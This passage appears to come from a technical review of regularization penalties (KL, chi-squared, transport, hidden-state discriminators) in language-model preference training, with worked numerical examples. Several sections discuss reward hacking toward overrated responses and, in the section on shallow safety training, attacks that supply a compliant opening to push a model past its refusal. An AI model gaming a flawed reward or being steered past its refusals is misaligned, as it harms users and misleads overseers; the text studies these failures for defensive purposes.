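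In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) give another argument for chi-squared. They study functions f whose curvature never falls below some positive level. This includes chi-squared but not reverse KL, whose curvature is 1/z and vanishes for large density ratios z. For these functions, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε with no coverage condition, while for reverse KL it also grows with a coverage coefficient. But they score a policy by reward minus the penalty, so part of the advantage comes from counting closeness to the reference model as success.

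### Chi-squared over visited states

For an agent that acts over many steps, a penalty can compare the choices at each step or the situations the agent ends up in. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes the second approach by applying a chi-squared penalty to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. Small changes in individual actions may barely affect a penalty on actions, yet together they can lead the agent to states the reference policy would never visit.

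Its central result is that optimizing a proxy reward under this penalty provably improves the true reward, provided the two are correlated under the reference policy. The same idea works for single responses in a few lines. If β is large enough that chi-squared cuts no response to zero, the optimal density ratio satisfies z − 1 = (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. Multiply both sides by the true quality v of each response and average over the reference model:

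change in average quality = covariance of r and v / β

Any positive correlation is enough for an improvement, no matter how strange the reward model's errors on rare responses are. With a smaller β, the probability of some responses drops to zero and this simple formula no longer holds. The correlation also has to hold on the prompts and the reference model's responses to them, so doing well on easy pairs isn't enough.

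*Correlated Proxies* compared chi-squared and KL penalties on both actions and occupancy in several simulated environments designed to elicit reward hacking. Penalizing occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalizing actions in every environment. Chi-squared was less sensitive to its coefficient than KL and often reached a higher true reward. Occupancy is hard to compute, so the experiments estimated the divergence with a second network trained to distinguish the trained policy's behavior from the reference policy's. This estimation adds a source of error that penalties on known probabilities don't have.

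### Whether KL penalties cause mode collapse

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the textbook description of reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering" doesn't carry over to language models. That description is therefore not a good reason to switch to forward KL when a model's answers become too similar. It applies when a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to closely match the optimum under either divergence, so the shape of that optimum matters more.

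With typical settings, the optimal distribution is narrow under both penalties. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally likely answers multiplies their odds by e^100 under reverse KL. Equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds under both penalties, so neither switching penalties nor lowering β can make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some work, including implementations of the online method GRPO, may have estimated the forward KL while intending to use the reverse. Developers who inherit such code should check which one it computes.

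Their fix, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward instead of the divergence. Among the sampled answers that score above a threshold, it takes the one the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, y₀, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(y₀) + β log [ π_ref(y₀) / π_ref(y) ]

The bonus exactly cancels the differences in the probabilities that the reference model gives to good answers, so under reverse KL the optimal policy is equally likely to produce each one. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model received a point for answering either 1 or 2 in the right format. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model was more likely to produce. Many MARA runs produced both about equally often. On creative questions, a smaller model trained with MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, as measured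 by a reward model not used in training. Two standard methods scored 1.28 and 1.32. MARA also produced more distinct kinds of answer, but it did not do better on every measure of diversity. Its gains on a drug-design task were modest.

The first test doesn't fully support the claim "by construction", since the objective preserves the starting odds of 1 and 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, the training algorithm must have contributed to the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It divides each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards when there is no penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead propose using other f-divergences to remedy the loss of variety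 and skills in training with verifiable rewards.

In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required.

MARA also removes the reference model's protection against rare, overrated answers. Suppose a good answer has reference probability 0.2 and correctly scores 10, while an overrated answer with reference probability 0.0001 also scores 10 and everything else scores 0. With β = 1, the ordinary reverse-KL optimum gives the overrated answer a probability of 0.05%. If that answer is sampled, MARA's target gives it 50%. MARA's bonus suits tasks where a program can verify every answer. With a learned reward model, a rare high-scoring answer may be a valuable discovery or a scoring error, and MARA promotes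 both equally.

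## Penalizing each token or the whole response

Labelers judge whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, so a developer can measure its divergence from the reference model at either level. Exact calculations at the two levels agree for the reverse KL but can differ by a factor of millions for chi-squared. Most practical losses differ from the exact KL because they weight tokens unequally or compare the models on text that the policy didn't generate.

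### The chain rule

Since a response's probability is a product over its tokens, the log of its density ratio is a sum over them. Averaging that sum over the policy's responses gives the chain rule:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ ]

Here KLₜ compares the two models' distributions for token t after the same prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the average runs over prefixes that the policy itself writes.

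Suppose a reply to a harmful prompt starts with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The reference model picks "Sorry" with probability 0.2 and the policy picks it with probability 0.6, which gives the 0.38 nats calculated earlier. Suppose the rest of the reply adds 0.5 nats of divergence after "Sorry" and 2 nats after "Sure". The total divergence is then 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.48 nats. If the developer takes the later prefixes from the reference model's replies instead, the same policy scores 2.08, because more of those replies start with "Sure". Taking them equally from the two sides of a preference pair gives 1.63.

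Weighting tokens by position also makes the per-token and whole-response penalties differ. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the two agree when training doesn't discount later steps. Reinforcement learning often does discount them in other settings. With a discount factor of 0.99, divergence at the 200th token would count 14% as much as divergence at the first.

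### Chi-squared multiplies over tokens

Chi-squared divergence does not add up over tokens in this way. If we drop the factor of ½ from the earlier definition, 1 plus the divergence is the average density ratio under the policy. If the tokens are independent, this average is the product of the per-token averages. For 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.05 each, the per-token divergences sum to 5, but the divergence of the whole response is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. For 400 tokens, the sum is 20 and the divergence of the whole response is about 300 million.

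A developer who chose chi-squared to stop a rare, overrated response therefore has to apply it to whole responses. In the earlier example, chi-squared at β = 1 held a response with reference probability 0.0001 and 10 points of mistaken reward to 0.11%. Suppose that response has ten tokens, each with a reference probability of about 0.4. With the factor of ½ restored, a policy that always gives this response has a penalty of about 5,000 when computed on the whole response, but only 7.6 when summed over its tokens. Since 7.6 is less than the 10 points of mistaken reward, the best policy under the token-level penalty gives the response at least 24% of the time. Chi-squared preference optimization keeps the protection because it uses the density ratio of the whole response.

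### A reversed verdict and a change of tone

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The reference model opens with "Yes" 2% of the time and "No" 98% of the time, then explains the answer in about 200 tokens. A policy that swaps these probabilities has a divergence of 0.96 × ln 49, or about 3.7 nats, from the reference model. The explanation also changes completely, but this adds nothing to the divergence as long as the policy continues after "Yes" just as the reference model would.

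Another policy gives the same verdicts in a warmer tone, which adds 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens, or 10 nats in total. The KL penalty is therefore smaller for reversing medical advice than for adopting a warmer tone. The tone change would have the smaller penalty only in replies of fewer than about 75 tokens. The result also holds when the verdict spans several tokens, because the minimum divergence for an event depends only on its probability before and after the change.

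| Penalty, with chi-squared lacking the ½ | Reversed verdict | Warmer tone |
|---|---|---|
| KL, at either level | 3.7 | 10 |
| KL, averaged over 200 tokens | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared, summed over tokens | 47 | About 20 |
| Chi-squared, whole response | 47 | Over 100 million |

Only the token-level chi-squared penalty penalizes the change in the verdict more than the other change, because it grows fastest when a single choice shifts a lot. But it fails to stop the overrated response, so a developer can't get both protections by penalizing only tokens or only whole responses.

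At β = 0.1, reversing the verdict takes a reward gap of 0.78, which corresponds to labelers preferring the wrong answer 69% of the time. A developer watching the average KL per token would see it rise by about 0.02 on such prompts and could easily miss the change. Logging the KL separately for each position would make the change visible if the verdict comes at a predictable place.

### What the training code differentiates

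Training programs estimate the KL from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies the two most common estimators. Let r be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. K1 is −log r, and K3 is r − 1 − log r. For the first token in the "Sorry" example, K1 is 1.10 when the policy writes "Sorry" and −0.69 when it writes "Sure", while K3 is 0.43 and 0.31. Both average 0.38, the true KL, but K3 varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it.

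Training requires the gradient of the penalty, which in this example is the rate at which the penalty grows as the log-odds of "Sorry" rise. Tang and Munos show that differentiating a correct estimate of the penalty usually gives an incorrect gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each sample and the chance of drawing that sample, and automatic differentiation of the estimate misses the second effect.

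| Quantity used as the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| K1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| K3 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.46 | 0.43 |

When used as a loss, K1 adds only noise to the gradient, whatever the value of β. K3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, the mix-up that GX-Chen and colleagues suspected in GRPO implementations. The squared log ratio overestimates the KL here, but its gradient is correct.

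The gap between 0.40 and 0.43 is unimportant, but it widens as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the policy has cut the probability of "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.001, the pull back toward the reference is about 36 times stronger under the forward KL than under the reverse. So code with this error could protect a disappearing refusal better than the developer intended. But nearly all of that pull comes from the one sample in a thousand that still contains "Sorry", and a run that draws a few responses per prompt will rarely include it.

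Computing a separate loss at each token also ignores that token's effect on later ones. The exact gradient multiplies the direction that makes a token more likely by the sum of the log ratios for that token and all later ones, while the token-level loss uses only the token's own ratio. In the example, replies that start with "Sure" go on to diverge by 2 nats and those that start with "Sorry" by 0.5, so a shift toward "Sorry" reduces the later penalty. Including this reduction lowers the gradient from 0.43 to 0.07. The token-level loss omits it, so it resists the shift toward refusing about six times as strongly as the objective requires. If the later divergences were swapped, it would resist too weakly. With K3, the token-level loss also applies the forward KL at each token to prefixes sampled from the policy, and Tang and Munos point out that the result isn't the gradient of any divergence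 between whole responses.

Tang and Munos found these errors in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. The harm the errors do depends on how far the policy moves during training. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a small divergence, using K3 as a loss gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL to using the correct token-level gradient. They then trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL, starting from a large divergence. K3 made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the KL and the whole-sequence gradient reduced it faster.

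Shah and colleagues also compared putting the estimate in the reward with using it as a loss. Subtracting K1 from the reward, instead of differentiating it, gives the correct gradient for the whole response. In training on mathematics problems with fresh samples, K1 in the reward and K3 as a loss were both stable. K1 as a loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried.

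Of the two stable settings, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, it improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, relative to K3 as a loss. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so the correct gradient did not consistently help most outside the training domain. Lower values of β also did better in both settings, so some of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty. None of these tests measured refusals, honesty or other behavior related to values.

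When the samples come from an older version of the policy, as in large asynchronous runs, all four settings have biased gradients. K1 in the reward still did best, and it is a reasonable default for a developer who wants the reverse-KL prior.

### Methods that give tokens different weights

Some methods change the token penalties on purpose, usually because a preference depends on a few words. Zeng, Liu and colleagues introduced one of the first, TDPO, in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They had noticed that DPO's divergence grows faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. Let F⁺ be the sum of the forward KL over each next-token choice along the preferred response, and F⁻ the same sum along the rejected one. Their first loss is

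L = −log σ( βh − β( F⁻ − F⁺ ) )

where h is again the difference between the two responses' log ratios. At the first token, both responses have the same prefix, namely the prompt. Their forward KL terms are equal there and cancel, so if the verdict is the first word, this loss adds no penalty for reversing it. Further along, the loss falls when the policy diverges more on the preferred response.

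Zeng and colleagues prefer a second version, TDPO₂, which multiplies the extra term by a coefficient α and blocks the gradient through F⁺. It does restrain the first token, since the gradient through F⁻ remains. It adds no penalty for changes along the rest of the preferred response or on prompts outside the data, such as the soup recipe. In the forged-prescription pairs, TDPO₂ keeps the policy close to the reference model once the instructions have begun, where a developer might want the policy to learn to stop.

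On a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, TDPO₂ reached 67% accuracy, compared with 60% for TDPO₁, the first version, and 59% for DPO. Both versions of TDPO gave more varied responses than DPO. These results support the claim about diversity but don't show which behaviors the method preserved.

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to set a weight, or mask, for each token from the reference model's hidden states. This mask multiplies the token's KL, and a second mask, which may be the same one, multiplies its log ratio in the preference loss. A KL weight of 0.1 acts like dividing β by ten at that position. If the mask gave the tone tokens a weight of 0.1 and the verdict a weight of 1, the warmer tone would add 1 nat to the penalty and the reversed verdict 3.7, so the reversal would become the more heavily penalized change.

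The mask is not guaranteed to do this, because it trains on the same loss that the penalty is supposed to restrain. As published, the loss rises with divergence along the preferred response and falls with divergence along the rejected one, so the mask can reduce the loss by shrinking toward zero where the policy has diverged on the preferred response. SparsePO therefore penalizes changes only lightly wherever the mask is small, and a developer has to inspect the mask to find those places.

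In the simplest test, which rewarded positive film reviews, the words that expressed an opinion had high rewards and stayed close to the reference model. SparsePO also allowed much more KL divergence overall with little or no loss of reward. Other results were mixed. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with SparsePO on helpfulness and harmlessness data averaged 6.7 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 5.7 for DPO and 7.2 before preference training. SparsePO summaries balanced relevance and variety better but scored lower on a measure that combines faithfulness to the source with diversity. DPO did better on one programming test, and SparsePO did better on one measure of another.

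Se-DPO has the most worrying effect on verdicts. It gives each token its own coefficient, βₜ = β/cₜ, where the credit cₜ averages 1 over each response (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026). A small network sets the credit from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. By the paper's analysis, credit should be high, and the coefficient therefore low, where the reward is large and its estimate is reliable, which usually means that the reference model was confident. If the reference model gives a verdict 98% of the time, its confidence is high from the start, and the implicit reward becomes large as soon as training begins to reverse the verdict.

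If the verdict in the medicine example had a credit of 10, reversing it would count as 0.37 nats instead of 3.7. The other tokens would have slightly less than average credit, so the penalty for changing the tone would rise from 10 nats to about 10.4. The method penalizes changes to decisive, confident tokens less and changes to all other tokens slightly more. This helps when the labels are right about the verdict but makes matters worse when they are wrong.

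This reading of Se-DPO is approximate. Giving each token its own coefficient creates a separate normalizer for each prefix. Unlike DPO's single Z, these normalizers don't cancel once the two responses differ. Zhao and colleagues drop the leftover terms and argue that keeping the average credit at 1 limits the error. The credits also change during training, so no fixed prior describes the method. In one run, only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early on were still there at the end.

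On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO had higher win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (50.6% vs. 40.8%) and Arena-Hard (43.3% vs. 36.2%). But its MT-Bench score was 6.9, below both DPO's 8.2 and the 7.9 of the model before preference training. The drop was smaller with a second set of labels, and a 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three benchmarks. The decline on the larger model is a reason to test for lost behavior before adopting Se-DPO.

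In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) scale β with token rewards from a DPO-trained model. To make the problem solvable, they take prefixes from the dataset instead of the policy, so their penalty also doesn't account for the later divergence a token leads to.

A mask can also depend on how training is going. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the KL penalty to a token only if it did better than average and the policy is becoming more certain there. Suppressing a warning that scored below average therefore incurs no KL penalty. The penalty compares the policy with its previous version, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total from a frozen reference model. On mathematics benchmarks, the method improved average accuracy over GRPO by about two points.

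### Two targets for the same reward

Token-level and response-level training can lead to different policies even when both use the reverse KL correctly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives the optimal policy for each, using a penalty that measures distance from the sampler, the policy that generated the data. The response-level optimum is the exponential tilt derived earlier, with the sampler as the reference model. The token-level optimum multiplies the sampler's probability for each token by exp(A/β), then normalizes at each prefix. A is the token's advantage, which is how much better the final reward is on average if the sampler picks that token and then continues as usual.

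For example, suppose the sampler opens with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and β is 1. Every reply that starts with "No" has a reward of 1. After "Yes", one continuation in a hundred has a reward of 10 and the rest have 0. The optimal policy under the response-level penalty gives the 10-point reply 98% of the time. The token-level form scores "Yes" by its average reward under the sampler, which is only 0.1. The probability of "Yes" therefore falls from 50% to 29%, although the policy almost always picks the 10-point continuation after "Yes".

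The response-level form thus puts little penalty on shifting toward rare, high-scoring responses in a single update. The token-level form favors tokens that already lead to good results when the sampler writes the rest of the response. This protects only briefly against an overrated response. If the updated policy then replaces the sampler, "Yes" leads to the 10-point reply almost every time, and the next update raises the probability of "Yes" above 99%.

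The two optima coincide if the normalizers sum to the same total along every response. Zhang also shows that the token-level form recovers the response-level optimum if it values each token by the best penalized continuation instead of the sampler's usual one. When repeated updates move the sampler, a penalty anchored to it doesn't limit the total distance from the original model. A developer who wants that limit also has to keep a frozen reference model.

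### Why summed log ratios favor length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small shifts add up in long responses. Suppose training makes the dataset's style slightly more likely, raising the log ratio by 0.05 at every token. A 400-token response gains 20 nats and a 200-token response gains 10. At β = 0.1, the longer response gains one more point of implicit reward than the shorter one, only because it is longer. If labelers often pick the longer response, this general shift lowers the loss without teaching the model why those responses were better. Zhu and colleagues describe exploiting length in this way as a known tendency of DPO.

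One correction, used in R-DPO, subtracts α points of reward for each token in a response before the loss is derived. This adds α( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) inside the sigmoid. With α = 0.002 and a winner that is 200 tokens longer than the loser, length accounts for 0.4 points of the reward gap, so making the winner more likely reduces the loss by less.

SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, so long responses no longer benefit from adding up many small gains. But this also shrinks the effect of a single decisive word, especially in long responses. The reversed verdict changes the log-probability by 3.9, which becomes 0.2 in a 20-token response and 0.02 in a 200-token one.

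A weighted average can avoid some of this dilution. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) trains image-description models on pairs consisting of a description and a version in which someone has corrected its errors. It gives extra weight to the passages that differ between the two versions, then divides by the total weight so that longer descriptions gain no advantage. On one benchmark, the full method reduced descriptions of objects that weren't in the image by more than half compared with DPO. It also used TDPO₂'s token penalty and preferences between images, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

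### Safety training and the first few tokens

Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma and finds that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The model often goes on to comply if something gets it past those tokens, such as an attack that supplies the start of a compliant answer.

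The chain rule helps explain why such shallow training is easy. Once the policy has written "I'm sorry", the reference model would usually continue with a refusal too, so the later tokens add little KL. But the reference model rarely stops halfway through a harmful answer, so training the policy to do that reliably would add much more. Suppose that once the reference model has begun the instructions for forging a prescription, it breaks off and refuses one time in a million. With the earlier reward gap of 3 points and β = 1, the exact optimum refuses at the outset 83% of the time, but once it has begun the instructions, it breaks off only about 20 times in a million.

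At β = 0.1, the exact optimum would almost always break off a harmful response after its opening, so the objective doesn't require safety training to be shallow. But in online training the policy soon stops writing harmful openings, and the reward and penalty then have little effect on what follows them. DPO's rejected responses do contain such openings, followed by more of the harmful instructions. The loss makes those tokens less likely but gives the model no example of a refusal that could replace them.

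One remedy in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* is to constrain a safe model's next-token distributions more tightly at early positions than at later ones during further fine-tuning. If the KL at the first five tokens counted 20 times as much as elsewhere, reversing the verdict in the medicine example would have a weighted penalty of 75, compared with 15 for the warmer tone.

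The weights assume that the important decision comes early. If a model reasons first and gives its verdict at the 150th token, reversing that verdict would again add only 3.7 to the penalty. Such a penalty also preserves whatever the reference model does at the start of its responses, so it helps only if that model already refuses when it should.

Later work suggests that the training data and schedule can extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. In all three models tested, a staged training schedule lowered it about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged schedule. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening tokens.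 This is stronger evidence than the suppression, because the displacement experiments showed that making an unsafe response less likely doesn't guarantee that a refusal takes its place.

A model's hidden activations can also indicate that a response is harmful even as the model continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the activations there. A linear classifier could use these activations to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer further into the response. The activations at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. A penalty on next-token probabilities would miss this information whenever the model keeps writing the same words.

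## Penalizing changes in meaning or internal representations

Penalties on next-token probabilities ignore what the hidden activations contain, and they also treat any two different words as equally far apart. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) illustrate the second problem in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* with the task of describing a picture of a small cat. If the reference model answers "cat", one policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table", these penalties count both policies' answers as equally far from the reference.

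Suppose the reference model gives "cat" a probability of 0.94 and gives "kitten", "dog" and "table" 0.02 each. A policy that swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten" has a reverse KL of 0.92 × ln 47, or about 3.5 nats. Swapping "cat" and "table" instead gives the same value. Every f-divergence assigns equal values to these two swaps, because it adds up one term per token and each term depends only on the two models' probabilities for that token.

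A good reference model reduces the problem because its probabilities already reflect meaning. If it gives "kitten" a probability of 0.05 and "table" one in a million, raising "kitten" to 0.94 adds 2.6 nats of KL divergence, while raising "table" to 0.94 adds 12.8. The problem arises mainly when the reference model is so sure of one wording that it gives a synonym and an unrelated word similarly low probabilities. Three methods try to fix this by measuring distances between words or hidden states instead of comparing probabilities alone.

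### Transport between tokens

Every language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Wasserstein Policy Regularization, the method of Na and colleagues, uses the distances between these vectors. It asks how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the reference model's next-token distribution into the policy's:

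W( π, π_ref ) = the smallest possible Σ P(i, j) · C(i, j), summed over all pairs of tokens

Here P(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from token j to token i, and C(i, j) is the distance between their embeddings. The amounts leaving each token must add up to its probability under the reference model, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under the policy. If "kitten" is at distance 0.2 from "cat" and "table" is at distance 1.0, the two swaps have transport costs of 0.18 and 0.92.

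Finding the exact minimum at every position of every response would take too long with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Na and colleagues therefore subtract a small multiple, 1/λ, of the plan's entropy, which favors plans that spread probability over several routes. The best plan then has a simple form, P(i, j) = u(i) · exp( −λC(i, j) ) · v(j), and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the unknown factors:

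1. Set every v(j) to 1.
2. Choose each u(i) so that the amounts arriving at token i add up to the policy's probability for it.
3. Choose each v(j) so that the amounts leaving token j add up to the reference model's probability for it. This usually upsets the sums from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle. The experiments used λ = 100, with 10 rounds for summarization and 50 for dialogue.

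The penalty for a sampled token i is φ(i) = (1/λ) log u(i), and training subtracts βφ(i) from the reward. φ(i) is the rate at which the transport cost rises as the policy gives token i more probability. If the reference model always answers "cat", φ(i) is essentially token i's distance from "cat", so the penalty is 0.2 for "kitten" and 1.0 for "table", apart from a constant that all tokens share.

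The pseudocode by Na and colleagues has a minus sign before the logarithm, but their proof defines u(i) as exp( λφ(i) ), which requires a plus sign. With the minus sign, training would reward distance, so anyone who implements the method should check it. The penalty is also incomplete for whole responses, because the derivation drops a second term as a constant even though it varies with the prefix, which the policy's own earlier tokens determine. The gradient for the current token is still right, but the training signal doesn't fully count the later divergence that token leads to.

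To save time and memory, the method computes distances only to each token's 512 nearest neighbors and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the sampled one, and lumps the rest together. With these shortcuts, training took 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty, and peak memory use rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

### Rare tokens lose their protection

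The transport penalty implies a very different prior from KL. For a single token choice, ignoring the small entropy term, the objective is the sum of P(i, j) · ( r(i) − βC(i, j) ). The best plan therefore moves all the probability of each reference token j to whichever token i has the highest r(i) − βC(i, j), regardless of the reference model's probability for i.

Under reverse KL with β = 0.1, raising a token from 1% to 99% takes a reward gap of 0.92, or 1.84 if the token starts at one in a million. Under the transport penalty, any gap larger than β times the distance moves all the probability to the higher-reward token, whatever its initial probability. At β = 0.1 and a distance of 1, that threshold is 0.1, which corresponds to labelers preferring the new token 52.5% of the time. A gap just above the threshold is also enough to eliminate a rare token entirely. A larger β raises the threshold,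 but it still doesn't depend on how rare the token is.

Total variation is the special case in which any two different tokens are a distance of 1 apart. In the earlier example, the total variation penalty gave the overrated response 100% of the probability, and a transport penalty at β = 1 would do the same if all distances were below 10. The entropy term hardly changes this at λ = 100. The cutoff at 512 neighbors may prevent some of these shifts because it stops probability from moving to distant tokens, but probability can still move to nearby ones. The transport penalty is therefore better suited to a developer worried about odd wording than to one worried about errors in the reward.

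### Opposites lie close together

A transport penalty is small when a model replaces a word with a synonym, as intended, but it may also be small when the model replaces a word with its antonym. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ in one word and lead standard embedding methods to place "hot" near "cold". *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) reports that opposites often fall into the same embedding cluster because they share a subject, such as temperature, and differ along a single axis of polarity.

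*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors align in direction) of synonym and antonym pairs in three language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model showed a modest difference between synonyms and antonyms at the embedding layer, but it vanished in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors in all kinds of pairs came to point in almost the same direction, and only a slight difference returned at Llama's last layer.

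Diera and Scherp also trained linear classifiers to tell from the activations whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, a general term and a specific one, the reverse, or unrelated. On Llama, the classifier for the best layer identified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs. Particular directions in the activation space therefore contain information about opposition, but an overall measure of closeness barely reflects it.

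In the question about two medicines, the reference model answers "No" 98% of the time and "Yes" 2%. Swapping these probabilities moves 0.96 of the probability from "No" to "Yes". If the distance between the two words is 0.25, a number invented for illustration, the transport cost is 0.24, much less than the 0.92 for "table" in the earlier example. A penalty meant to protect meaning would then resist a dangerous answer much less than a nonsensical one. Before training, a developer should check the actual distances between words like "Yes" and "No" in their own model.

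The distances can also be corrected, because the method accepts any table of nonnegative costs. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* describes counter-fitting, which adjusts finished embeddings to move listed antonyms apart and listed synonyms together. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, built such contrasts into the vectors and distinguished antonyms from synonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the part of speech, which still leaves many errors. Word lists also don't cover verdicts that depend on a phrase, such as "safe" versus "safe only if you skip a dose".

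### The win rates for transport

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. For each penalty they searched over eight values of β and kept the best model. GPT-4o then compared its responses with those of the model trained with reverse KL:

| Penalty | Win rate against reverse KL, summaries | Win rate against reverse KL, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
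| Wasserstein | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| Alpha-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.304 | 0.524 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 |
| Forward KL | 0.040 | 0.564 |

Each comparison used 50 prompts and repeated the sampling five times, for 250 judgments. At that size, a win rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the two results for Wasserstein are unlikely to be due to chance. With Gemma-7B on summaries, however, the win rate over reverse KL was only 0.532, about one standard error above 0.5. A 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.560 on dialogue. The repeated sampling also doesn't measure how much results would vary across training runs.

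Small changes to the method shifted the 2B model's summarization result by about as much as the gains themselves. Against reverse KL, the result was 0.644 with cosine distance, 0.536 with 30 Sinkhorn rounds instead of 10, and 0.328 with five rounds. Training the 2B model with distances from Gemma-7B's embeddings gave 0.556, so using a larger model's embeddings didn't help. In code generation, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of problems on the first try with the transport penalty and 8.3% with reverse KL.

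The comparison with the other divergences is less informative than the one with reverse KL. The paper's formula puts f(z)/z into the reward for each sampled token, where z is the density ratio, but the correct gradient requires f′(z). The two differ by a constant only for reverse KL. If the policy has halved a token's probability, so that z is 0.5, the formula for forward KL gives that token a penalty of 1.39, compared with 0 for a token whose probability hasn't changed. Training then pushes the token down further, when forward KL should pull it back up. Na and colleagues attribute the poor results of forward KL and total variation to exploding ratios, but this error could also explain them. The chi-squared penalty in the table also applies to tokens, so it doesn't test the whole-response version that protects against overrated responses.

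There is some direct evidence that the transport penalty tracks meaning better than KL does. Na and colleagues correlated each penalty, with its sign reversed, with BERTScore, which uses another model's embeddings to rate how similar two texts are. On summaries the correlation was 0.22 for the transport penalty and 0.17 for KL, and on dialogue it was 0.17 and 0.02. All four correlations are low. The two penalties correlated with each other at 0.92 during summarization training, so on most text the choice between them makes little difference. None of the tests measured whether a model kept its refusals or warnings, or whether it reversed a verdict.

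### Matching hidden states with a discriminator

The second remedy compares the two models' internal representations. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" in wording but close to "Good morning to you" in meaning. The paper's method, GANPO, adds a penalty on hidden states to an existing preference loss such as DPO or SimPO.

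GANPO runs the policy and the frozen reference model on the same prompt and response from the preference data, and takes each model's last-layer hidden state at every token. A second network, the discriminator, reads a sequence of these states and scores how likely it is to come from the reference model. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the policy so that the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's states from the reference model's. Generative adversarial networks, which GANPO is named after, use the same alternating training to produce realistic images.

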